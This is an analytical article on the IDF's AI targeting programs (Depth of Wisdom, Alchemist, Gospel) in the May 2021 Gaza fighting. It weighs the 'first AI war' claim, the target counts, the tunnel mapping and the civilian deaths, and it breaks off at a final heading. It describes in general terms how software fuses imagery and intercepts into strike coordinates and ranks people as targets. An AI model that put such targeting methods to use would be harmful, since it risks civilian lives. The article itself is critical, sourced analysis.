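# Depth of Wisdom and Israel's "first AI war" in Gaza, May 2021

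## What happened in May 2021, and why was it called the first AI war?

Depth of Wisdom is a computer program that Israeli military intelligence built for use against armed groups in the Gaza Strip. Its name became public on 27 May 2021, six days after a round of fighting there ended, when Anna Ahronheim published *Israel's operation against Hamas was the world's first AI war* in The Jerusalem Post. Ahronheim listed it with two other new programs, Alchemist and Gospel. The headline became much better known than the programs' names, and it has shaped most later writing about the fighting.

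### Eleven days of fighting

The violence grew out of weeks of tension in East Jerusalem, where Palestinian families in the Sheikh Jarrah neighbourhood faced eviction and Israeli police clashed with Palestinians around the Old City during Ramadan. On 10 May Hamas, the Islamist movement that governs Gaza, fired seven rockets towards Jerusalem. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) responded with a campaign called Operation Guardian of the Walls. In *Security Council Briefing On The Situation In The Middle East* (2021), UN envoy Tor Wennesland reported more than 1,500 Israeli airstrikes. Egypt, the United States, Qatar and the UN helped broker a ceasefire, which took effect early on 21 May.

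*Implementation of Human Rights Council resolutions S-9/1 and S-12/1* (2022), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), gives a fuller count. Palestinian armed groups fired 3,240 rockets and 1,158 mortar rounds towards Israel, and the IDF fired 1,768 missiles and 2,455 shells into Gaza. The fighting killed 261 Palestinians, of whom 67 were children and at least 130 were civilians. OHCHR attributed at least 241 of the deaths to Israeli attacks. Palestinian rockets that fell short may have caused at least 18 more, and OHCHR could not attribute two deaths to either side. Wennesland counted 13 deaths in Israel. Rockets and mortars killed nine Israelis and three foreign nationals, and an anti-tank missile killed a soldier. The *Protection of Civilians Report* (2021) by OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office, also gives 13.

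The Israeli intelligence unit 8200 intercepts and analyses communications and other signals, and Grey Dynamics' *Unit 8200* compares it to the US National Security Agency. Siman-Tov (2022) writes in *How Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming Israeli Intelligence Collection* that it also leads the IDF's adoption of AI, and Ahronheim credited its soldiers with the algorithms behind all three programs. Unit 9900, also an intelligence unit, works with satellite, aerial and other visual and geographic intelligence. Ahronheim reported that in May 2021 it could detect changes in the terrain automatically, which allowed the IDF to find and strike a rocket's launching position after the rocket had been fired. Its soldiers used satellite images to find 14 launchers next to a school.

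### Running out of targets

The IDF had been trying for some years to stop running out of targets during conflicts in Gaza. Between wars, its intelligence officers fill what they call a target bank, a stock of approved targets such as command centres, lookout posts and weapons stores. In earlier Gaza conflicts that stock ran down quickly because the air force hit the best targets in the first days, Hamas moved people and weapons to new hiding places, and analysts could not find the new places fast enough. The Jerusalem Post (2023) gave this account after visiting the target bank's headquarters. Noah Sylvia likewise writes in RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* that the air force used to exhaust its known targets within a few weeks.

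Tal Mimran, a lecturer at the Hebrew University who has worked for the Israeli government on targeting, described the old pace of finding targets in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). He said a group of 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days. At that rate, one group would need at least twelve years to produce a list of 1,500.

Aviv Kochavi, who became the IDF's chief of staff in 2019, ordered the creation of the General Staff Targeting Directorate to fix this. Its targeting centre had been running for about a month when IsraelDefense's *IDF Intelligence Launches New Targeting Center* (2019) appeared in March 2019. Gaza had priority. The directorate was to bring together, for the first time, Military Intelligence's data science and machine learning to acquire targets. In machine learning, a branch of AI, software infers patterns from data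 instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The IDF had therefore announced the method, and described it as a first, two years before the war that made it famous.

The Post reported that by 2023 the unit approved about 100 targets in ten days, up from ten, and could connect the evidence against a new target in three minutes instead of 24 hours. AI did not account for all of this improvement, because the IDF had also brought together about 200 trained targeting soldiers from many different offices. Officers who used to withhold information from one another, or dictate it over the phone for someone to write down by hand, now sent it electronically. The Post's reporter listed this reorganisation as one of three causes of the improvement, and nobody has published figures that separate its effect from the software's.

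### The briefing behind the headline

Ahronheim's main source, an unnamed senior officer in the Intelligence Corps, said that AI had for the first time been "a key component and power multiplier in fighting the enemy". The officer also called the operation "a first-of-its-kind campaign for the IDF", which limited the claim to one army's history. Ahronheim then wrote, without quoting the officer, that the military "is calling" the operation the first artificial intelligence war, and the headline added "world's", which widened the claim to the history of war.

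Apart from its reporting on particular programs and tunnels, the article makes three general claims. One is that the IDF had adapted civilian technology to build a single platform for all its data on armed groups in Gaza: intercepted signals, imagery, reports from human sources, and maps. This fits what IsraelDefense had reported in 2019, and no one seems to have disputed it.

Another claim concerns the supply of targets. Ahronheim wrote that the IDF had gathered thousands of targets over the previous two years and hundreds more in real time during the fighting. The senior officer said that this let the military "continue to fight as long as it needs to". Reports from during the fighting are more mixed. After a week, Maj. T., head of a department of the target bank, told The Jerusalem Post that the bank was still full. But on the Thursday before the ceasefire, as Zitun reported in *IDF: Most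 main targets in Gaza have been hit*, Military Intelligence officials said that it was almost depleted. The IDF had already struck most of the significant targets prepared in advance and was now producing new ones using AI, cross-referencing of sources and analysis of anomalies. AI was evidently being used to address the shortage, but had not obviously ended it.

How many targets did it add? The officials who have spoken since do not agree. Kochavi, in Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, an interview from 2023, said that the directorate's "machine", once activated, generated 100 new targets a day during the operation, of which the IDF attacked half, where it had once produced 50 in Gaza in a year. Col. Yoav, the commander of Unit 8200's AI centre, gave a much smaller number in IsraelDefense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders,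 says top IDF commander*: 200 new targets in the whole operation. The two may have been counting different things, or the machine may have run at full speed for only a few days. The gap matters all the same. If the IDF attacked half of 200 new targets, they account for roughly one in fifteen of its 1,500 airstrikes. If it attacked 50 a day for eleven days, they account for more than a third. (Both sums are rough, since a target can take several strikes, and AI may also have helped to fill the bank before the war.)

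Kochavi's figures vary too. In JNS's *IDF identifies 'as many targets in a month'* (2022), Kochavi said that the IDF now produced a year's worth of targets in a month or two, a gain of six to twelve times. A hundred a day against 50 a year is a gain of more than seven hundred times. Some of the difference must come from comparing a wartime surge with a peacetime routine, so the larger number is a poor measure of what AI does. Kochavi was not a neutral witness either. Kochavi told Ynetnews that a senior general had objected before the war that artificial intelligence doesn't win wars, and that he went back to the general afterwards and asked, "So, what were you saying?"

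The last general claim, that AI helped to shorten the war, is the weakest. Ahronheim reported it as the military's belief, with no evidence beyond the speed of finding targets. The war lasted eleven days, compared with 50 in 2014, but Maj. T. had said during the fighting that the IDF wanted a brief operation and therefore struck high-rise buildings and other large targets early, instead of waiting for weeks as it had in 2014. The IDF also sent no ground troops into Gaza, and foreign mediators were pressing for a ceasefire. Any of these factors could have made the war as short without AI.

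Inconsistent death tolls suggest that the briefing received little checking. Ahronheim's article states in one place that the IDF killed more than 150 Hamas and Islamic Jihad operatives, and in another that the IDF put the number at more than 100. The higher figure is hard to reconcile with OHCHR's later count, which allows for at most 131 non-civilian deaths.

### How the label spread

Other outlets took up the story within days, mostly without adding to it. On 30 May Slashdot's *Jerusalem Post: Israel's Gaza Strip Bombing Was 'World's First AI War'* reproduced long extracts. Faulkner's *Israel: Latest battle against Hamas was the first Artificial Intelligence war* credited the Post and repeated the same officer's words. The EurAsian Times, relying on the Post, went further and wrote that the IDF had claimed the world's first use of AI and supercomputing in a war. It also wrote that an IDF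 unit had created an application after the 2014 war that helped soldiers predict rocket launches from sensor data.

By July, *First "AI War"* (Dunhill, 2021) had applied the phrase to a swarm of AI-guided combat drones over Gaza, a technology that Ahronheim's article does not mention. That month, Ahronheim's *The AI game changer* repeated the officer's quotation and the claim about a shorter war in nearly the same words. Some years later, a contributor to the Georgetown Security Studies Review stated as fact that the 2021 operation "was" Israel's first AI war.

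Separate mentions of the "first AI war" label therefore usually trace back to the same briefing. The claim that AI tools helped produce targets in May 2021 has better support. Zitun reported it before Ahronheim did, and Kochavi and Col. Yoav later confirmed it on the record. However, all four either drew on the IDF or spoke for it.

### First in what sense?

The label "first AI war" is wrong if it means the first war in which anyone used AI. Irit Idan of Rafael, which makes Iron Dome, told Ahronheim for the July article that the system uses AI, and Iron Dome has been shooting down rockets from Gaza since 2011. The IDF began mining large intelligence datasets in 2010, under Kochavi, then head of Military Intelligence. Sylvia points out that militaries have for decades used computers to collect and sort intelligence for targeting. The nearest foreign parallel is Project Maven, which the US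 military announced in 2017. Its software scans drone footage and flags vehicles, people and weapons for intelligence operators. The announcement doesn't prove that Maven was used in combat, but the idea of having software search raw intelligence so that analysts can choose targets was not new in 2021.

Scale is a more reasonable test, but it is hard to apply because armies do not publish how many of their targets began as machine suggestions. The IDF's own figures for 2021 range from 200 targets to 100 a day, and later operations soon exceeded them. In November 2023, Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy* put the directorate's output at about 150 targets a day.

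The claim holds up best as the officer actually stated it. This was the IDF's first large campaign since the targeting directorate opened, and its commanders regarded AI as central to how they ran it. But "central" is their judgement, which outsiders cannot test without knowing how the campaign would have gone with the analysts alone.

Liran Antebi, a major in the Israeli Air Force reserve who directed the program on advanced technologies at the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, has made the fullest favourable case. In *Has Artificial Intelligence Triumphed over Terrorism?*, Antebi (2022) wrote that the IDF attacked more than 1,500 targets and achieved "exceptional results" against complex ones, while keeping the rate of harm to civilians low. Antebi treated "the first artificial intelligence war" as a nickname that the operation had earned through its mix of air defence,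 standoff weapons and intelligence systems. This claim is broader and more defensible than Ahronheim's headline, but it makes AI's contribution harder to identify, since one of the main successes listed is Iron Dome's interception of 90 per cent of the rockets aimed at populated areas.

The claim about civilians is more doubtful. It has some outside support. Matthias Schmale, who headed the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in Gaza, spoke on Israeli television of "a huge sophistication" in the strikes, though he also spoke of their viciousness and ferocity. But at least roughly half of the dead were civilians, and OHCHR had serious concerns about whether the IDF had complied with the rules that protect them. A strike that lands exactly where its planners intended can still kill civilians nearby. Antebi has since made the historical claim more modestly, describing the IDF in Calcalist's *The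 IDF was among the first militaries in the world* as "among the first" to put AI into operational use.

Israeli sources have also given the title to other wars. Ynetnews' *IDF expands use of artificial intelligence in Gaza war against Hamas* described the war in Gaza that began in 2023 as an opportunity to use AI tools "for the first time in combat". Those tools came from the directorate that runs the IDF's communications and computing, not from Unit 8200, and the report acknowledged that the Intelligence Corps and the air force had started earlier. Even so, its claim of a first use in combat conflicts with the description of the May 2021 war as the first AI war.

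In 2025 a former senior officer told The Jerusalem Post that the first AI war was the one then under way in Gaza, Lebanon, Yemen and Iran, though the newspaper noted that the IDF had said the same of the 2021 conflict. *Artificial Intelligence in the Iran War Established a New Standard* (Gity, 2025) described that year's war with Iran as the first large-scale conflict in which AI was "indispensable". When Israel and the United States went to war with Iran in 2026, Ynetnews' *The first AI war?* called that campaign the first full-scale AI war and suggested that the operations in Gaza had been the pilot.

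## What is known about Depth of Wisdom, Alchemist and Gospel?

Public information about the three programs is uneven. A senior officer has explained roughly how Gospel finds a buried rocket launcher. Several people have described Alchemist, but they disagree about what it does. Little is publicly known about Depth of Wisdom beyond its name.

### Depth of Wisdom

Ahronheim mentioned Depth of Wisdom only once and did not explain what it did, though she did explain the other two programs. She also did not name any program when she described how the IDF had mapped the Metro, its nickname for Hamas's tunnel network in Gaza. She attributed the map to "a massive intelligence-gathering process" that used big data to combine many kinds of intelligence. The senior officer who briefed her credited years of work by the whole intelligence division.

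Some people nevertheless assume that Depth of Wisdom mapped the tunnels. No official seems to have said so, and it is unclear who first made the connection. They may have inferred it by elimination, since Ahronheim's article didn't say what Depth of Wisdom did or which program mapped the tunnels. The word "depth" may also have suggested tunnels, though it could just as well mean depth of understanding.

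Ahronheim described Depth of Wisdom as the work of Unit 8200, but Israel National News credited the work on the tunnels to Unit 9900, the imagery unit. According to its report, the unit's staff used AI to analyse drone pictures and readings from dedicated sensors, and followed changes on the ground over several years. Intelligence personnel drew up two maps of Gaza, one of the surface and one of what lay beneath it.

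The other substantial source is Elizabeth Dwoskin's December 2024 investigation for The Washington Post, republished by the NZ Herald. Dwoskin interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the IDF's AI systems and obtained documents. She listed Depth of Wisdom among the IDF's "algorithmic programs", along with Alchemist, Hunter and Flow. Hunter gives soldiers on the battlefield direct access to information, and Flow lets them query several datasets. She did not explain what Depth of Wisdom does. She reported that Gospel's algorithms produce the coordinates of tunnels, and that its image recognition could detect tiny changes across years of satellite pictures that suggested Hamas had dug a new tunnel under farmland. The most detailed public account of AI finding tunnels therefore concerns Gospel. Depth of Wisdom may also have contributed, since combining so much intelligence could easily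 have taken several programs, but there is no published evidence that it did.

The IDF has not published what data Depth of Wisdom uses, what kind of model it is (if it is a model rather than a search tool or a database), or how often it makes mistakes. Dwoskin's list suggests that it still existed in late 2024, but it is unclear whether the IDF uses it today. Its Hebrew name is also hard to establish, which makes it harder to follow in the Israeli press than Gospel, whose Hebrew name, Habsora, is well known. "Depth of Wisdom" is presumably a translation, and Hebrew reports on the program may exist under a name that nobody has matched to the English one.

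### Alchemist

Four descriptions of Alchemist are in circulation, from people with very different knowledge of it. Ahronheim's relied on the IDF's briefing in 2021. Tal Mimran has given two. *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, which he wrote with the researcher Gal Dahan, discussed Alchemist among the IDF's warning and defence systems in April 2024. He gave the other in an interview for AFCEA's *Targeting Tomorrow*, where he said he had taken part in the meetings at which experts weigh the intelligence, risks and legality of a target that a system has found. The fourth comes from Sam Cranny-Evans, a British defence analyst, whose remarks to a Turkish news agency reached English readers at third hand in Jordan News' *Israel utilizes specialized AI in attacks on Gaza*.

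| Source | What Alchemist does |
|---|---|
| Ahronheim | Warns troops in the field of possible attacks, on a tablet that every unit commander had |
| Mimran and Dahan | Brings data together on one platform, identifies targets, and warns troops of threats such as suspicious movements |
| AFCEA (Mimran) | Collects information for other programs to sort and turn into targets |
| Jordan News (Cranny-Evans) | Receives intelligence that others have collected and analysed, as Gospel does |

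These accounts could each describe part of one system. Software that warns a patrol has to receive data from many sensors, and the suspicious movement that sets off a warning might also be worth attacking. But Mimran's account for AFCEA goes further and gives Alchemist a fixed place in a chain of programs. Alchemist collects the information, then a program called Fire Factory evaluates it and sorts it into categories that may reveal threats to soldiers or possible targets. Finally, in Gospel, "everything crystallizes into possible military targets for attack".

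This chain doesn't fit well with what else is known. In the article with Dahan, Mimran described Fire Factory as a program that uses data about previously approved targets to calculate how much ammunition a strike needs, propose a timetable, and prioritize targets. Much of that work requires a target that has already been found, so it belongs after Gospel, not before it. The collecting stage is doubtful too. Dwoskin reports that Unit 8200 and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had already built a shared database called "the pool" to hold all military intelligence, and that Gospel lets soldiers search it. If so, it is unclear what Alchemist would need to collect. Mimran's experience was of the meetings at the end of the process, where people argue over a finished recommendation, and he may have given a reporter a simplified picture of the earlier stages.

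The warning function has the best support. The IDF described it in its own briefing and included a practical detail, the tablet. Mimran and Dahan also described it, though they wrote only that Alchemist "seems" to have both defensive and offensive uses.

The only case on record that might show how well Alchemist's warnings worked is ambiguous. Immediately after describing Alchemist, Ahronheim reported that troops near the village of Netiv Ha'asara had received an alert about possible anti-tank fire at their jeeps. An anti-tank missile then killed St.-Sgt. Omer Tabib there, the only Israeli soldier to die in the fighting. Ahronheim did not write that Alchemist had sent the alert. If it had, the warning was correct but did not save him. Nobody has published how many warnings Alchemist gave in May 2021 or how many were false alarms. This matters because commanders who receive too many false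 alarms will start to ignore the tablet.

### How Gospel finds a target

Much more is public about Gospel, mainly because Yoav Limor interviewed Col. Y., one of Unit 8200's two deputy commanders, for Israel Hayom's *No target is un-hackable. Period* (2021). The interview appeared on 20 September, four months after the fighting. The other deputy was responsible for collecting intelligence and Col. Y. for using it, so he was well placed to know how Gospel worked. He was also proud of the unit, which he called "a national treasure".

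His example was a pit from which a Palestinian group fires rockets. Somebody digs the pit, moves the earth away and perhaps stretches a cloth over the hole. An algorithm searches images from satellites, lookout posts and other sources for disturbed ground and for the cloth, which, as Col. Y. put it, "looks no different from any clothesline in Gaza". It also works out how many days the digging took. The system then combines all this with other intelligence and produces a set of coordinates.

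Combining the clues is the important part, because a sheet on the ground or a hole is weak evidence by itself. A sheet covering a hole that someone dug over several nights is stronger evidence, particularly if people mention the same field in an intercepted call. An experienced analyst could do each step, but no team of analysts could check every field in Gaza every day.

The coordinates then go to people as a recommendation. Col. Y. said that this "doesn't eliminate the need for analysis". That agrees with Ahronheim's account, in which Gospel made recommendations to the research division of Military Intelligence, whose staff used them to produce targets for the air force.

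Dwoskin's sources later confirmed the example and filled in some of the machinery. The IDF trained an image recognition algorithm to search thousands of satellite photographs for the particular fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging. A former officer told her that the tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. The wider effort drew on drones, F-35 aircraft, underground seismic sensors and intercepted communications, and matched them with phone numbers, social media profiles and membership of chat groups. Gospel itself was an "umbrella system" that gathered the estimates of hundreds of smaller algorithms. Analysts traditionally had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to approve it before it entered the target bank. (How far the IDF kept to such checks after October 2023 is a separate matter.)

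Gospel is therefore probably a collection of programs rather than a single model, and some of them may not use machine learning. Mimran told AFCEA that at certain points the rules are "as simple as if/then", which describes an ordinary hand-written program.

Noah Sylvia is sceptical that Gospel does as much as people say. In the RUSI commentary, Sylvia argued that a program that created targets itself would have to accept data in many formats, judge each item's relevance and reliability, combine it with existing records and, according to some reports, estimate civilian casualties. That would put it far ahead of anything other armies use, and Sylvia doubted that commanders would trust it. Sylvia thought it more likely that software finds patterns and marks places that deserve a closer look, while people create the targets.

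For buried launchers, this differs less from Col. Y.'s account than it seems to, because a pilot needs to know little beyond the launcher's location, which software provides by marking the right patch of ground. Sylvia's doubts carry more weight for other kinds of target. To propose striking an apartment, for example, a system would need information on who uses it, when, and who lives next door, and Col. Y. did not explain how Gospel would determine any of this.

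Sylvia also pointed to reports that Gospel gives no reasons for its choices, but there is now evidence against this. Mimran and Dahan reported the IDF's statement that Gospel shows analysts the information behind each recommendation in an understandable form, and Dwoskin heard that analysts could double-click on a prediction to see what had led to it. Another of Sylvia's questions still has no public answer. The IDF has said that it wants a "complete match" between Gospel's recommendation and a human analyst's before a strike, but it has not explained what happens when they differ. Agreement is also a much weaker check if analysts see Gospel's recommendation before reaching their own view, because people tend to go along with a confident suggestion.

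### A separate system for finding people

Col. Yoav described a different tool at a conference at Tel Aviv University in 2023. He said that AI had identified commanders of Hamas's missile units, among others, during the 2021 operation. Users give the system a list of people whom intelligence has already incriminated, and within seconds it finds other people it rates as dangerous. He said the same job used to take hundreds of investigators several weeks. IsraelDefense wrote that this system "joins" Alchemist and Gospel, which implies it is separate from both. It sounds much like Lavender, a program that scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, but the published account of the talk does not use that name.

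Finding people this way is harder than finding holes in the ground. The system presumably looks for people whose behaviour or contacts resemble those of the people on the list. A man who often phones a missile commander may be his deputy or his brother. Any mistake in the original list will also affect the results. Col. Yoav gave no figure for how often the system picked out the wrong person.

He did say that the unit had updated the system about 150 times during the operation, or roughly 14 times a day. He meant this as a sign of agility, and it probably was, but it also means that any test before the war was of a version that soldiers soon stopped using.

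### What the target counts show

Col. Y. told Israel Hayom that during the operation Gospel "alone created hundreds of new targets in only four days". Col. Yoav gave a figure of 200 for the whole operation, and Kochavi gave 100 a day.

Kochavi's number is the one writers most often connect with Gospel, but he did not mention Gospel when he gave it. In the Ynetnews interview, which The Jewish Press (2024) dates to 30 June 2023, he said the "machine" was the Targeting Directorate, "a unit comprising hundreds of officers and soldiers, powered by AI capabilities". Dwoskin later presented the same figure as a before-and-after comparison for Gospel, crediting software with the work of several hundred people. Kochavi had stressed in 2022, as JNS reported, that the IDF "almost didn't have to build new sensors", so in his view the gain came mostly from better use of data it already had.

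Writers have linked the figure of 200 targets to different programs and even different wars. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), Mimran, Dahan and two colleagues linked it to the war that began in October 2023. Two months later, Mimran and Dahan linked it to Gospel and the 2021 operation. IsraelDefense had earlier attributed the targets to Unit 8200's AI tools in general. Dwoskin wrote that the IDF had used data science to hit 450 targets in the 2021 war, which she misdated to June. She cited a talk by an 8200 commander at Tel Aviv University, probably the same one.

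The numbers may be less contradictory than they look. If the directorate produced 100 targets a day for only the four days that Col. Y. mentioned, the total would be 400, close to Dwoskin's 450. If the IDF attacked half of them, as Kochavi said, it attacked 200. This is only arithmetic, and Col. Yoav spoke of 200 new targets, not 200 attacks, but four days at that rate is at least more plausible than eleven.

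The estimated improvement depends heavily on the earlier pace used for comparison. Kochavi's comparison implied a more than 700-fold increase. Antebi told CTech that the IDF had produced 200 "quality targets" in 12 days, which would previously have taken a year, so the new method was about 30 times as fast. Mimran's estimate is closer to Antebi's. He told AFCEA that Gospel provides about 200 targets in a week to ten days, and that 20 to 30 officers would need around 300 days to find as many. But the old pace he had given OPB was at most half as fast as the one he gave AFCEA.

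Even an exact count of targets would not measure Gospel's accuracy. To judge that, an outsider would need to know what share of its recommendations were wrong and what share of the real targets it missed. A program that recommended every patch of disturbed ground in Gaza would miss very few launchers, but most of its many targets would be gardens and building sites. Nobody has published how many recommendations the analysts rejected, or how often a strike on a Gospel target hit what the system had predicted. Col. Y.'s remark about the clothesline shows how easily such a system could go wrong, but he did not say how often it had mistaken washing for camouflage.

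Kochavi said the IDF attacked half of the new targets, but this doesn't show how good the intelligence behind them was. Officers may have left the other half alone because the intelligence on it was bad, but they may equally have had no aircraft free, found too many civilians nearby, or run out of time before the ceasefire.

When Limor pointed out that Palestinian groups had still fired some 4,000 rockets at Israel, Col. Y. hinted that the machine had missed targets. He said it was only a few months old and "not hermetic", though he thought it would overcome the problem. The number of rockets does not measure Gospel's failures, because some may have come from launchers that the IDF knew about but could not reach in time.

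Mimran has made the boldest claim about target quality. He told AFCEA that human teams begin to accept weaker intelligence as a war goes on, whereas Gospel's first target and its 200th are "essentially of the same level of quality". If this is true, consistency is a better argument for the system than speed, because he has seen poorer targets lead to violations of the laws of war. But he offered no data, and consistency would be an advantage only if the targets were good from the start.

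## Did the IDF really map Hamas's tunnels?

Israeli military sources told Ahronheim that they had mapped hundreds of kilometres of Hamas's tunnel network, the Metro, under residential areas and knew almost everything about the tunnels. The EurAsian Times took this to include their depth, width and routes. On 20 May, the day before the ceasefire, the IDF tweeted that Hamas had spent a decade building the Metro and that "in just 5 days, we neutralized it".

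These statements combine several claims, and the evidence is better for some than for others. The IDF could have known where a tunnel ran without knowing who was in it, and it could have bombed a tunnel without putting it out of use for long. AI may have done much of the mapping or very little.

### Looking for tunnels from above

Intelligence staff drew the underground map with Unit 9900's help, relying partly on the traces that digging leaves on the surface. *Subterranean Operations* (Andrews, 2025), a study for the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned, says these include disturbed earth, new construction, and ventilation shafts disguised as harmless structures. Each trace marks a point on the surface, and analysts have to infer what lies underneath. The map is therefore likely to be least reliable between shafts.

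Tunnels are especially hard to find in Gaza. Most entrances are inside buildings, where satellites and drones can't see them, and some tunnels are 30 metres deep. Sensors that pick up the sound of digging work less well in Gaza's sandy soil than in the rock of southern Lebanon. Ground-penetrating radar can detect a hollow space, but only a trained specialist can tell a tunnel from a natural formation.

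Harmless structures can also look like tunnels. Lt. Col. Y., who heads the underground branch of the IDF's Southern Command, described one case in Israel Hayom's *Beneath Gaza, Israel's war with Hamas has only begun* (February 2026). When ground troops entered Gaza in 2023, the first brigade across the fence found two shafts and reported that it had blown up a tunnel. The shafts turned out to be for pumping water to farms. An analyst looking at a satellite picture would have had less evidence than those soldiers had at the site.

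### Did the IDF know the routes?

Some of the best evidence that the IDF knew a good deal about the tunnels comes from Hamas's side. Al-Monitor's *Hamas claims Israel cannot destroy tunnel network* (2021) describes Basil Salhieh as a former head of Hamas's military wing. In early 2021 he warned in video messages that Israel had a map of the tunnels and would try to demolish them in the next war. Hamas's leaders ignored him, and the military wing arrested him for posting the videos.

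Hamas also changed how it dug after the war, according to an Israeli intelligence source in *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, a 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call. The source said that Mohammed Sinwar, who was responsible for improving the tunnels, noticed that Israel bombed in straight lines and decided to add branches. Adding branches would have been a sensible response if the bombs had been following real tunnels.

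The IDF knew many routes, but later evidence suggests it did not know almost the whole network. Once Israeli troops were inside Gaza, Lt. Col. Y. said, "the terrain produced more information than we ever knew". According to his records, the shafts that soldiers have examined now number closer to tens of thousands than to a few thousand. Andrews also writes that the fighting revealed an even larger network than the Israelis had thought.

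Lt. Col. R., who commands the IDF's 603rd Combat Engineering Battalion, told Israel Hayom in 2026 that there were still "surprises all the time" in the depth and length of tunnels. He said intelligence gives his soldiers an assessment but not the exact points where a tunnel begins and ends, so they have to find those themselves. He recalled that before the war the IDF regarded locating an underground site as an achievement. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that it knew almost everything in 2021.

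The difference between estimates of the tunnel network's length can't show how much the IDF had missed. The usual figure before October 2023 was about 500 kilometres. Andrews cites later reports of 350 to 450 miles, or roughly 560 to 725 kilometres, an apparent increase of 60 to 225 kilometres. The earlier figure came from Hamas, as Reuters' *Inside the tunnels of Gaza* reports, and the IDF does not seem to have published a total from its own map.

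Hamas also kept digging after May 2021. Lt. Col. Y. put the average pre-war rate at six to 11 metres a day. If he meant the rate for each tunnel, a single team working every day from the ceasefire until 7 October 2023 would have dug between five and ten kilometres. Around 40 teams could have dug 225 kilometres even at the slower rate, and six or seven could have dug 60 kilometres at the faster one. Hamas may well have had that many teams. Eyal Weizman, an architect who leads the research group Forensic Architecture, wrote in *Tunnel Vision*, an article in the London Review of Books, that the diggers needed traffic rules to keep teams from running into one another. New digging could account for the whole difference, although some of those teams must have been repairing old tunnels.

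### Al-Wahda Street

One attack showed what could happen when the IDF knew too little about a particular place. Just before 1 a.m. on 16 May 2021, Israeli aircraft began a four-minute bombardment of al-Wahda Street and four nearby streets in the centre of Gaza City. Three residential buildings collapsed, killing 44 civilians, 18 of them children. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza Apparent War Crimes During May Fighting* (2021) put the number of strikes at 18 to 34, along about a kilometre of road. None of the witnesses Human Rights Watch interviewed had heard of any warning to leave.

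The IDF said it had been aiming at tunnels. It later told The New York Times that the target was an underground command centre, and admitted it had not known the centre's size or exact location. Human Rights Watch inferred from the length of road bombed that the IDF believed the centre was somewhere along that stretch.

The IDF attributed the collapse to something going wrong underground. It had set the bombs to explode below the surface, intending to damage the tunnels and spare the buildings. An Israeli official told The Independent that munitions stored underground might have brought the buildings down, but that the air force had found no evidence of this. In a report carried by the NZ Herald, an official called the collapse of one building "a freak event". Experts consulted by The New York Times concluded that at least one section of that building fell without a direct hit, after bombs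 struck the street or pavement nearby.

The collapse was more foreseeable than the word "freak" implies. Commanders went ahead with the campaign against the tunnels even though, according to an air force source who spoke to +972 Magazine, professional staff had tried to warn them beforehand that buildings might fall and that nobody fully understood what the bombs would do.

Human Rights Watch found no evidence of a command centre or a tunnel, and judged the attack unlawful. Its researchers visited the street three times and studied satellite images, but they could have missed something deep underground. The IDF was in a much better position to settle the matter. It said it had a detailed map, and it could have released the part showing a site it had already bombed. It had not done so when Human Rights Watch published its findings ten weeks after the attack.

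### Did it know who was inside?

The largest attack on the Metro depended on persuading Hamas's fighters to enter it. Gross (2021), citing IDF statements, reported that around midnight on 13 May, about 160 aircraft dropped about 450 missiles on 150 targets in northern Gaza in nearly 40 minutes. Troops and tanks had gathered at the border, and the IDF wrongly told foreign reporters that a ground invasion had begun. The IDF later blamed a "miscommunication", but according to Weizman, the announcement was a deliberate deception to make fighters take up their positions in the tunnels, where the air force could bomb them all at once.

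The IDF had spent years preparing this plan, called Lightning Strike. Guy Hazoot, a reserve brigadier general, said the IDF expected it to kill 500 to 800 fighters, and Weizman gave a range of 600 to 1,000. Hazoot told +972 Magazine that bombs exploding in a tunnel also fill it with carbon monoxide, and that the IDF had meant to use the gas to kill people the blast did not reach. This would have reduced the need to know exactly where people were. The IDF has called the allegation that it uses this technique baseless.

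Most of the fighters stayed out of the tunnels. Al-Monitor (2021) reported that only a few dozen were inside, because Hamas's leaders did not believe Israel would risk a ground invasion so early. The Jerusalem Post's *Why did the IDF attack on Hamas's 'Metro' not go as planned?* also judged that the attack had missed its goal, though it called the intelligence behind the plan impressive. Its estimate of 300 to 400 deaths must be wrong, since OHCHR counted only 261 Palestinian deaths in the whole campaign. Weizman wrote that Hamas lost only a handful of people and that the IDF admitted in August that the plan had failed. He also cited the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights, which counted 39 Palestinians killed that night, 14 of them children.

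The IDF did sometimes find people underground. On 11 May it bombed a tunnel leading towards Israel after learning that a Hamas unit had entered, killing 18 fighters, according to a Walla report summarised by World Israel News. A list of the dead compiled by the Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center (2021), an Israeli research body, includes at least four Hamas members who died in a tunnel near Khan Yunis that day, perhaps in the same strike.

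The next day the IDF killed Bassem Issa, the commander of Hamas's Gaza City Brigade. Ahronheim presented the strike as a model of precision, saying that Issa was in a tunnel under a high-rise building surrounded by six schools and a clinic, and that no civilians were killed. The centre's list confirms that Issa died and names at least one other man killed with him, but a list of fighters cannot show that no civilians died, and that claim seems to rest on the IDF's word.

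Even if the account is true, the strike was probably not typical. The +972 Magazine investigation of tunnel strikes does not discuss Issa, but its sources said that intelligence on people underground almost never provides an exact coordinate. It usually gave them an area, sometimes hundreds of metres across. They were describing the war that began in 2023, after Hamas had added branches to its tunnels, so locating people may have been easier in 2021.

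Israel could not find the two men it most wanted, Mohammed Deif, Hamas's military commander, and Yahya Sinwar, its leader in Gaza. Col. Y. of Unit 8200 told Limor (2021), in *There is no target that cannot be cracked. Period*, that the government had wanted to locate and kill both men. His unit played a major part in the search but "could not make a breakthrough". He did not say whether either man was in a tunnel. Still, his account shows that a good map of the tunnels is little help in finding a particular person, who can move between tunnels or stay above ground.

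### How much did the bombing destroy?

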